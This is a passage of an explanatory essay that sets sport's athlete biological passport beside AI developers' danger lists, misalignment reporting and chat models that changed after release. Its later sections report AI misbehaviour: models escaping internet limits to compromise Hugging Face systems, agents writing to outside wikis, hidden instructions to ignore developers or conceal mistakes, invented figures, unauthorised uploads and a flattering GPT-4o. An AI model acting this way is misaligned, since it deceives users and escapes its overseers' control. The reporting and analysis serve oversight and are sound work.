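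The two tests differ partly because they look for different things. *A comparison of methods to generate adaptive reference ranges in longitudinal monitoring* notes that methods for finding lasting shifts are poorly suited to isolated abnormal values. Cumulative sum charts, which add up small departures from a target, can detect a small or moderate shift quickly. The passport's combination of single-value limits and a sequence check reflects the need to detect both isolated abnormal values and lasting shifts.

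### How well the passport detects EPO

*Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists* (Heuberger, van Eenoo and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of a version of the passport. The researchers gave 48 trained cyclists weekly injections of either EPO or a placebo for eight weeks, and neither the cyclists nor the laboratory knew who had received which. The EPO doses averaged 5,000 units a week in the first half and 7,000 in the second, and were meant to raise haemoglobin by 10–15%. The researchers took seven blood samples from each cyclist, the first before the injections began and the final one four weeks after they ended.

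One cyclist withdrew, which left 47 complete profiles, 23 from the EPO group and 24 from the placebo group. Two specialists at an anti-doping laboratory in Ghent separately judged each profile to be negative, suspicious or positive. Each picked out 21 of the 23 EPO users, a sensitivity of 91.3%. One raised no false alarms (100% specificity), and the other judged one placebo profile suspicious (95.8% specificity).

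These sensitivity figures count "suspicious" as a detection. The specialists called only 14 and 15 of the EPO profiles positive, or 61% and 65%. A suspicious profile would probably lead to more tests, so 91.3% is closer to the share of users who would attract attention than to the share who would face a ban. The trial also had too few placebo profiles to measure specificity precisely. A method that raises false alarms on about 12% of clean profiles would still have a 5% chance of raising none in 24.

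The researchers could not obtain WADA's software, so they built an approximation. Their conditions were easier than in sport, since they took samples at regular times before, during and after doping, and none of the cyclists had spent much time at altitude. Even so, both specialists missed one EPO user, because his values varied about as much as those of a cyclist on placebo.

The same trial shows why the passport is useful alongside a drug test. The standard urine test identified EPO in 63.8% of usable samples from the treated cyclists. It detected the drug in nearly all samples taken three to six days after an injection, but in none taken after 13 days. EPO's effect on the blood lasted longer than the drug remained detectable, so the passport depended less on when the cyclists were tested.

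Ashenden and colleagues (2011), in *Current markers of the Athlete Blood Passport do not flag microdose EPO doping*, tested smaller doses. They injected ten men with EPO twice a week for up to 12 weeks, starting with low doses and raising them gradually, and used blood results to avoid large swings in the number of young red blood cells. The men's total haemoglobin rose by 10%, equivalent to about two bags of transfused blood, but the passport software didn't flag any of them during the treatment.

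The software's only flag in this small group was a false alarm, raised for a man who had not yet received any EPO. His haemoglobin was 169 g/L and his reticulocytes were only 0.26%, which gives an OFF-score of 138.

Several differences could explain the gap between the two studies. Ashenden and colleagues used lower doses and applied 99.9% limits to both single values and sequences. The limit for single values is now 99%, which is easier to exceed. Ashenden's study also recorded only what the software flagged, whereas Heuberger and colleagues had specialists review the whole pattern. Small, regular doses raise blood values gradually, and the adaptive limits can shift with them. In another study that Heuberger and colleagues mention, participants began with very high doses and then continued on smaller ones, and all of them had at least one suspicious or abnormal measurement. The passport's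 sensitivity to EPO therefore varies, and a figure such as 91.3% applies only to the dose and sampling schedule tested.

### Altitude, plasma and illness

Many endurance athletes train in the mountains because thin air makes the body produce more EPO, which raises the same markers as manufactured EPO. Saugy, Schmoutz and Botrè (2022), in *Altitude and Erythropoietin*, reviewed more than 40 studies to compare the two. On average, manufactured EPO changed haemoglobin and the reticulocyte percentage about 1.7 times as much as altitude did, but the effects of very small doses were hardly distinguishable from those of altitude.

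The review compares training camps by multiplying altitude in kilometres by the hours spent there. Four weeks at 2,500 metres comes to 2.5 × 672, or 1,680 kilometre-hours. Larger totals generally went with larger increases in haemoglobin (a correlation of 0.78). In one study the review cites, 14 runners spent 27 days at 2,800 metres, and 64% of them had abnormal passport markers.

Software can allow for altitude if someone records where the athlete has been. Robinson and colleagues demonstrated this with a male endurance athlete who gave three of his samples above 2,000 metres. For the first of these, accounting for altitude raised his upper haemoglobin limit from 175 to 189 g/L, which made a false alarm less likely. By the end of the record, his limit was 171 g/L with the altitude information and 182 g/L without it, because the model that used the information no longer treated the high readings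 at altitude as part of his ordinary variation. Accurate records of an athlete's circumstances can therefore reduce both false alarms and missed doping.

Changes in plasma, the liquid part of blood, cause a different problem. The passport records haemoglobin as a concentration, which depends on the volume of plasma as well as the amount of haemoglobin. An athlete with 900 grams of haemoglobin in 6 litres of blood has a concentration of 150 g/L. If hard racing adds half a litre of plasma, the concentration falls to about 138 g/L without any loss of haemoglobin. Saugy and colleagues include studies of 14-day cycling races in which concentration fell by 7–8%. At altitude, the body loses plasma within hours, so the concentration rises before the marrow has had time to make new red cells.

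One answer would be to measure the total amount of haemoglobin. This also separates EPO from altitude better. Saugy and colleagues found that EPO's average effect on the total was four times as large as altitude's. But the usual measurement requires the athlete to inhale carbon monoxide, which is awkward for routine doping tests. Garvican-Lewis and her co-authors (2020) tried an alternative with 29 professional cyclists before, during and after a stage race. They used an ordinary blood test to estimate the effect of plasma volume and remove it from the adaptive model. Such corrections can explain some flags but may also create new ones, because the corrected values and limits differ from the originals.

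Illness and bleeding can change the markers too. However, research cited by Dragčević and colleagues found that the menstrual cycle has little effect on the blood profile, although female athletes often attribute a drop in haemoglobin to heavy menstrual bleeding. Inherited conditions are harder to assess because they may be rare and the experts may have few comparable profiles.

One disputed passport case involved the gene PIEZO1, which encodes a channel in the membrane of red blood cells. Some variants make the cells lose water and break down early, so the marrow releases more young cells to replace them. An inherited variant would have been present from the athlete's first sample, so any steady effect would already be part of the baseline. It could explain a sudden departure from that baseline only if it made the athlete's values fluctuate more than usual or changed how they responded to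 something such as training or altitude.

The length of the record, 43 samples, also matters in that case. If each sample had a 1% chance of a false flag on one marker, and the flags were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be 1 − 0.99⁴³, or about 35%. A single flag in such a long record would be weak evidence of doping, even if the athlete had no unusual gene. Several flags that fitted a known pattern, such as high haemoglobin and few young cells before major races, would be much stronger evidence.

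### Steroids, growth hormone and combined markers

WADA added a steroid module in 2014. It follows several ratios in urine, including testosterone to epitestosterone, and applies adaptive limits to them. *From population- to subject-based limits of T/E ratio to detect testosterone abuse* explains that this ratio is well suited to individual monitoring because it varies much less within one person than between people.

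The module's other ratios compare testosterone's breakdown products with each other or with testosterone. These ratios can change even if an athlete keeps testosterone and epitestosterone in balance, as users of BALCO's cream did. If the main ratio falls outside the athlete's expected range, the laboratory runs the carbon test for commercial testosterone.

A third module, for growth hormone, tracks IGF-1 and a fragment released when the body makes collagen, both of which increase after growth hormone use. WADA scheduled this endocrine module for the end of August 2023, together with steroid markers measured in blood, but Dragčević and colleagues still described it as pending in March 2024. They note that IGF-1 and the collagen fragment both vary a good deal within one person. This variation weakens an individual baseline, because the limits have to stay wide however many samples the athlete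 gives.

Researchers are also trying to judge several markers together. The usual software calculates separate limits for each marker, so it can miss profiles in which each value is acceptable but the combination is unusual. Eleftheriou, Piper and colleagues (2025) extended the adaptive model to assess several urinary steroids jointly. They had few confirmed abnormal values, so they used one-class classification, which learns the range of normal profiles and treats anything outside it as suspect. In 2026 other researchers proposed a single score that summarises the steroid module's five urinary ratios. These methods could make a profile more sensitive, but they still use only steroids that anti-doping scientists selected.

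### Unknown causes of a known effect

By 2011, drug companies had licensed six versions of manufactured EPO, and more than 90 copies were available in countries with weak drug regulation. Laboratories needed a new test for almost every new product. Sottas and colleagues argued that the passport could avoid this problem because the body changes much more slowly than the drug market. They expected haemoglobin to respond to any past, present or future drug that stimulated red cell production. They also expected the same markers to respond if an athlete inserted an extra copy of the EPO gene.

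The small-dose trial casts doubt on the strongest version of this claim, because a known drug raised total haemoglobin by a tenth without triggering a flag. The argument still holds for larger changes. If BALCO had made a secret version of EPO instead of a secret steroid, testers would not have needed a sample from a syringe to notice the change in athletes' blood. The steroid module can sometimes detect unknown steroids in the same way, because they may disturb the body's production or breakdown of known ones.

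Sottas and colleagues also proposed using the passport to keep athletes with abnormal profiles out of competition until their values returned to normal, without having to establish whether the cause was doping or illness. A temporary exclusion harms an innocent athlete less than a doping ban, so the authorities could accept weaker evidence for it. They would still need to allow for altitude and plasma changes, which can push a healthy athlete's values outside the limits.

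Every version of the passport detects unknown causes of a known effect. Scientists chose haemoglobin and reticulocytes, for example, because they are biologically linked to one such effect, an increased supply of oxygen. A new drug that dulled pain or delayed mental fatigue could improve performance without changing either marker or the urinary steroids.

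## The lists that govern advanced AI models

The largest AI developers publish documents that list the capabilities they consider most dangerous and describe what they will do if a model acquires one. These documents serve roughly the same purpose as the prohibited list in sport, except that each developer writes its own list, runs most of the tests and judges the results.

### What the developers name

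OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). All three concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

To add a capability to this list, OpenAI must be able to trace a plausible route from the capability to severe harm and measure the capability with a test. The harm must be one that people could not cause with the tools available in about 2021, and it must either take effect at once or be impossible to remedy. A danger that nobody has thought of cannot qualify, because OpenAI needs both a known route and a test.

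OpenAI also keeps five "research categories" for capabilities that it understands less well and that do not yet meet these conditions, though it still had to name them. They include deliberately underperforming in tests, undermining safeguards, and surviving and replicating without human help.

Other organisations have drawn the boundaries differently. The table compares OpenAI's current framework and its 2023 predecessor, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, with Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

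| Document | Main dangers it names |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
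| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; models that undermine human control |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research |

Every row lists weapons, but not all list manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported. The company argued that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the risks needed society-wide solutions. It said it would address them through its usage rules and misuse investigations. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a societal response did not relieve OpenAI of its own responsibility.

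Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list five months later. The two companies presumably saw much the same evidence, so a missing item may reflect a developer's criteria more than the size of the danger. OpenAI's own documents now cover the subject again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how the company's practices fit California law and the EU Code, has headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control.

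### From a named danger to a required safeguard

Cybersecurity shows how the 2025 framework is meant to work. OpenAI derives two thresholds from a threat model, an account of how the capability could lead to severe harm. An AI model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

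Testers then run automated evaluations. Reaching a preset score on one of them suggests that the model may have crossed a threshold. Testers use the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker would try to get past refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model could do when others use it.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can accept them or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by human experts. If it concludes that a model has reached High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must protect the model against theft and the public against misuse before release. OpenAI must also guard against harmful actions by the model itself before using it widely inside the company. The group only makes recommendations; OpenAI's leadership decides, and the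 board can reverse the decision.

For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This part of the framework became relevant on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI confirmed the classification on 1 September.

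OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company applied its strictest security rules to work on Astra, kept many training and testing jobs paused until they met those rules, and began to monitor every use of the model with tools. Some Astra work that met the rules continued. Test results and expert judgement in a named category had led to these restrictions within days, before anyone was sure that the model had crossed the threshold.

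Developers had taken similar precautions before. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that several companies released their most advanced models with extra protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. A list can therefore prompt developers to act on an uncertain danger, provided that the danger is on the list.

### What outsiders can check

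OpenAI published its thresholds instead of promising only to be careful, so anyone can compare them with what the company did. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Sixteen months later it had a model that might have reached Critical, and the 2025 text was still in force. OpenAI then said it would revise the framework, but the announcements on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November 2026 do not include a new version.

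Written commitments can also have legal force. Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, the state can seek a fine against a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. A court can establish whether a company ran a test and applied the safeguard the result required, but it would have much more trouble establishing whether a company kept a promise to watch for anything unusual.

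A short list also has practical advantages. In 2023 OpenAI explained that separate categories let specialists design the tests for their own field and try them on a version of the model tuned for the relevant misuse. Because this takes time and expertise, a company could not run a laboratory study for every conceivable danger, so it makes sense to concentrate on those that could kill thousands of people.

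The commitments are less definite than the thresholds suggest. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities and that the document reveals little about the tests. OpenAI also uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, though it must announce this, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

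OpenAI's written commitments to outside checks have become weaker. Its 2023 framework provided for independent auditors to examine the evaluations. Under the 2025 version, outsiders test a model if OpenAI thinks it warrants deeper testing and if such testing is "available and feasible".

### What became of the "unknown unknowns"

One of the five main elements of OpenAI's 2023 framework was a search for dangers outside its list, which it called "unknown unknowns". OpenAI described the list as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and assigned its Preparedness team to watch for new categories of risk and argue for adding them. The team was to send a monthly report on this and its other work to the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board.

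The plan included little detail about method. OpenAI intended to follow new research and monitor how people misused its models, both of which could reveal a danger somebody had already encountered. It did not propose to compare each model's overall behaviour with that of earlier models.

A sample scorecard in the same document gives unknown unknowns their own row, with an invented rating of "low". For each of the other four rows, OpenAI sketched tests that could justify the rating, such as hacking tasks that a model rated low for cybersecurity would have failed. It offered no tests for unknown unknowns, so a low rating there might mean only that nobody had found a danger yet.

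The 2025 framework has no such process, and its change log, which lists twelve key changes, does not mention the removal. OpenAI now reviews its tracked categories periodically or when it learns something significant, using its own research and advice from outside experts and the US government. These reviews could still reveal a new danger, but the framework no longer assigns a particular team to search for one or calls for monthly reports on its findings.

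Whether this matters depends partly on how many serious dangers there are. In the 2025 text, OpenAI says it believes that only a limited number of AI capabilities could pose new risks of severe harm. If that is right, a short list with occasional revisions might cover nearly all of them. The 2023 text gave more weight to the possibility that the list was incomplete. If OpenAI changed its mind, it did not explain what evidence led it to do so.

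The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Some work on unknown failures has continued as research. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that certain failures appear only when a model is used in the full variety of real situations. At OpenAI, she used reasoning models to infer from users' responses when a model had done something wrong. This method needs no list of failures, but it works only if users notice them and react. The 2025 framework does not make any release depend on the results of such a search.

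### Europe's duty to look for other risks

The EU Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for the most capable general-purpose models. It goes further than the developers' frameworks because a company that signs must assess the four dangers in the table and also run a process to identify other "systemic risks". These are large-scale risks to, for example, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

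The company has to consider what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and what tools and access it will have. It must also draw on incidents and on experience with similar models. The Code also requires some open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour instead of only working through a fixed set of questions. Because the Code includes tendencies as well as capabilities, it covers changes that OpenAI's three tracked categories would mostly leave out.

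This duty is harder to enforce than a threshold. WADA's class of non-approved substances also covers unnamed drugs, but its rule is fairly clear, because a health authority has either approved a drug or not. The duty under the Code is to carry out a search. A regulator can check whether a company did so and kept records, but would find it difficult to tell a thorough search that found nothing from a poor one.

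### When a changed model gets a new assessment

A developer also has to decide when a model has changed enough to test again. Early frameworks based this on effective compute, the computing power spent on training, adjusted for improvements in method. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test again whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic's 2024 policy set the threshold at a fourfold increase. In its first framework, also from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase.

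Under such a rule, nobody needs to suspect a problem before testing. But it works less well if a model can improve without much extra training, and OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning had made this possible.

The 2025 framework instead lists the events that require an assessment. OpenAI must assess every frontier model it plans to release, and any agent that substantially extends what its systems can do. It must also reassess an existing model after a significant change in the conditions of use, such as publishing the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or letting customers retrain it. Smaller updates require an assessment only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

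The rule for smaller updates depends on a baseline, because OpenAI needs earlier measurements and a forecast of the update's effect to recognise an unexpected increase in capability. The framework does not specify who compares the updated model with this baseline or how large the difference must be. It also creates a circular problem, since a developer may need to test an update to learn whether it needs testing. Because the rule refers only to capability, it would not cover an update that made a model more deceptive but not more capable.

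Under the EU Code, a company must update its risk report if it has reason to think that the old conclusions no longer hold, for example after more training or a serious incident. For its most capable models, it must usually update the report at least every six months even without such a reason, which can reveal a change that nobody suspected. Anthropic's 2026 policy similarly provides for risk reports every three to six months.

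Most of these triggers concern release, but a model can do damage before it is released. The incidents that led OpenAI to tighten its rules in 2026 happened during training and internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) therefore describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

### A ban added after the harm

The EU AI Act contains a different kind of list, which bans certain uses of AI. The bans took effect in February 2025 and include social scoring and, with some exceptions, software that infers employees' emotions. The original list did not mention AI-generated intimate imagery, although legislators completed it in 2024, five years after an app called DeepNude offered to turn photographs of clothed women into fake nudes.

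Early in 2026, users of the social network X prompted its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised pictures of real people. The EU amended the AI Act later that year. The Act's bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and AI-generated child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026.

The ban will come more than seven years after DeepNude, while WADA's ban came about eighteen months after the reports of carbon monoxide use in cycling. Better monitoring would not have shortened the delay by much, because the harm was already public. The Act requires the European Commission to consider once a year whether the list needs changing, but the European Parliament and the member states have to pass each amendment.

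For a victim, that is a strong argument against relying on lists. Supporters of lists could answer that the prohibition gives companies a clear rule and a date when it takes effect, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for breaking it. A general ban on harmful AI would have covered these images from the start, but companies and courts would have had to argue over what else it covered.

### Publishing cases before explaining them

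During 2026 OpenAI repeatedly found behaviour that its tests had not covered. One case involved an unreleased model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's admission that limited internal use of this model revealed unwanted behaviour that "existing deployment evaluations had not captured".

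In July, models taking an internal cybersecurity test got around limits on internet access and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cybersecurity was on OpenAI's list, but that category concerns what a model can do, so a high score would not have shown whether the model would attack a company without being asked to.

Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous, and did not cover every run in which a model had tools. It has since expanded the system, which takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. That demand for computing power is a reason to choose in advance what to monitor, although OpenAI's earlier choice left gaps.

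In another episode, reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this. Such a large jump in activity would have stood out against almost any baseline, but OpenAI's own tests would not normally include the edit history of a wiki it doesn't run.

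OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, along with six reports. "Misalignment" here means behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety teams decide whether to publish it. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, OpenAI plans to disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases may take longer.

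Under OpenAI's reporting framework, a case does not have to fit an existing category of danger. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) lists OpenAI's priorities as new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* explains that a case does not need to have caused harm or be part of a wider pattern. OpenAI is also willing to publish before it has established the cause or found a remedy.

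The first six reports cover the following behaviour:

- An unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions, including one to ignore its developer's messages, into summaries that it wrote in order to continue its own work.
- During training, instances of GPT-5.6 Sol used such summaries to pass on instructions to conceal mistakes from the user.
- A model used an access key that someone had left exposed online, failed to get the figures it wanted, and invented them.
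- Models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user, in one case so that the model could cite the file as a source.
- Models in separate training runs exchanged messages through an internal software repository.
- Agents working together shared a spreadsheet through a public website, although their instructions allowed only local files.

The 27 summaries with unrelated instructions that OpenAI found show why publishing early can be useful. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, the company saw no obvious reward in training that would explain the behaviour. If it had waited for an explanation, other developers would not have known to look for the same behaviour in their own models. But OpenAI discovered the summaries on 9 August, 22 days after the model wrote them, and the new deadlines start only after somebody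 has noticed a case.

The reports also cannot replace systematic measurement. OpenAI chose the reports, and The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) relays the company's warning that they do not show how often misalignment occurs. More reports could mean that models have become worse, or that employees are better at finding problems or more willing to flag them.

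OpenAI provided rates for one of the six behaviours, instructions to conceal mistakes or misbehaviour. Mediafax reports that OpenAI detected these instructions in 2.15% of the monitored summaries from GPT-5.6 Sol's training and in 0.27% of those from the training of GPT-6 Astra, a later model. This comparison with an earlier baseline suggests that the behaviour became about an eighth as common, although part of the fall could have come from different training tasks or changes in the monitor. OpenAI could make the comparison only because somebody had already noticed the behaviour and set the monitor to look for it.

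## Chat models that changed after release

The goblins appeared with a new release, but a chat model can also change while its name stays the same. In three well-documented cases from 2023 and 2025, many people had used the changed system before anyone could explain what had changed. Outside researchers compared the versions in the first case, and the developer investigated the other two after users complained.

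### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

In mid-2023 many enthusiasts believed that GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, had become worse. Some claimed that OpenAI had reduced the model's quality to save money, which the company denied.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June snapshots, or dated versions, of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. OpenAI offered these snapshots through its API, which other programs use to send requests to a model. They gave both snapshots of each model the same questions on eight tasks. The table shows some of the results from the current version of their paper.

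| Task and measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number: correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers: correct | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions: answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Code: accepted exactly as written | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Code: accepted once extra text is removed | 52.0% | 70.0% | 46.0% | 48.0% |

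The prime-number test attracted the most attention. It used 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, and the prompt included an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4's answers averaged 638 characters in March and about four in June, when it usually wrote just "[No]" and called almost every number composite.

Results on the other tasks were mixed. GPT-4's score on a US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, while its score on visual puzzles rose by about two percentage points. It answered 97.6% of opinion-survey questions in March but only 22.1% in June, when it often replied that it had no personal opinions. An agent that used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia improved from 1.2% to 37.8%, largely because the March version had not written its replies in the format that the agent's software required. James Zou, one of the researchers, told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse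 over Time*) that it was very hard to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

Some of the most informative measurements, such as reply length and mismatch rate, did not require knowing the correct answers. The mismatch rate is the share of questions to which the two snapshots gave different final answers. On the medical exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers changed. The June version corrected many old mistakes but made about as many new ones, so the total score did not reflect most of the change.

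Chen and colleagues also measured how often GPT-3.5's answers to the opinion survey differed between runs. Two runs of the March snapshot gave different answers to 2.8% of questions, and two runs of the June snapshot to 7.0%. The March and June snapshots' answers differed on 27%, far more than chance variation would explain.

### A lost ability or a changed habit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the prime-number result reflected a change in behaviour, not in capability. Every number tested in the first version of the study was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero.

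Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tested the models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost all of them composite. Even when the March version listed the divisors it needed to check, it usually didn't check them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were guessing and that retraining had changed the default guess. GPT-3.5's default guess had changed in the opposite direction, from composite to prime.

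The current version of Chen and colleagues' paper also tests composite numbers, and the March version of GPT-4 still does much better. But Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with any factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. About two thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who called those numbers composite and every other number prime would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. A score of 84% on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model can identify primes, though it does not prove that GPT-4 relied on the last digit. Chen and colleagues inspected eight of its answers and found the reasoning mostly sound.

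The happy-number task, added after the first version of the paper, is harder to pass by guessing. The model had to count the happy numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1.

GPT-4 was right 27.0% of the time in March and 32.0% in June when it was not told to work step by step. When it was told to, it was right 83.6% of the time in March but only 35.2% in June. This large drop appeared only because the June version did not follow the instruction. Testing whether it could still do the calculation would have required a prompt that made it write out the steps.

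The code results also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation. The June version put formatting marks around its programs, so the automatic judge rejected most of them. After the researchers removed the extra text, GPT-4's success rate was 70%, up from 52% for the earlier version. A monitor that recorded only the raw score would have shown a collapse in programming ability even though the programs had improved.

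Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this distinction doesn't help someone whose software has stopped working. A product built around prompts that worked in March can fail in June even if the model is just as capable. They also note that OpenAI kept old snapshots available for only a few months, so an outsider who wants a longer record has to save the model's answers while the old version is still available.

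Regular measurement can also show roughly when a model changed. *ChatLog* (2023) describes a running record of ChatGPT's answers in which scores moved in steps, between March and April 2023 and again between June and July. On one reading test, the score fell from 58.07% to 48.20% at the first step. Scores that stay level and then change suddenly suggest a new version, though the record is not enough to confirm that OpenAI released one.

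### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller explanation. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial on their own. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, so their ratings probably pushed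 the model further towards sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the update's mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, with mostly good results. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The small group appeared to like the new version.

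The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers who had spent time with the model. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The measurements looked good, and OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, but no test used to approve releases tracked it. Similarly, EPO was on sport's prohibited list in the 1990s before laboratories could detect it.

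The A/B test already used a baseline, since it compared the new model with the current one. Its weakness was the choice of markers. If training rewards answers that users rate highly, ratings will probably rise whether the answers become more useful or only more flattering. A more neutral marker, such as how often the model agreed with users who were wrong, might have revealed the problem. The share of replies that opened with praise would have been a cruder marker but easier to measure.

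The testers knew what earlier versions were like, which gave them an informal baseline. They noticed a departure from it without being able to name the change, which is what this type of monitoring is meant to do. But OpenAI could not estimate from their impressions how large the departure was, or how often a harmless update would feel odd to the same people, so it was hard to weigh their unease against the favourable numbers.

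OpenAI spent two days watching early use and feedback. By Sunday 27 April, the model was clearly not behaving as intended, and late that day OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation) to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this quickly once it decided to, because it had a working copy of the old model.

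Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process, which in effect added one item to the list of behaviours it checked for. More generally, it committed to block a release over problems with behaviour or personality, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It planned an optional trial phase in which volunteers could comment on some updates before general release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not actively announced this one because it expected the effect to be small.

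Promising to take testers' impressions seriously does not settle which impressions should stop a release. OpenAI had also measured the goblin habit, but the level did not look especially alarming at first. It traced the habit to the "Nerdy" reward only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4, when it found that this reward had favoured creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it examined.

By then the next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training. It used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, although OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as training material, so a habit can pass from one model to the next. If developers compare each release only with the one before it, a habit can grow over several releases without any single increase looking serious.

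### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In August 2025 some users of Anthropic's Claude models reported that the models' answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three faults in the hardware and software that run the models. Anthropic had not retrained the models, and it denied ever lowering quality because of demand.

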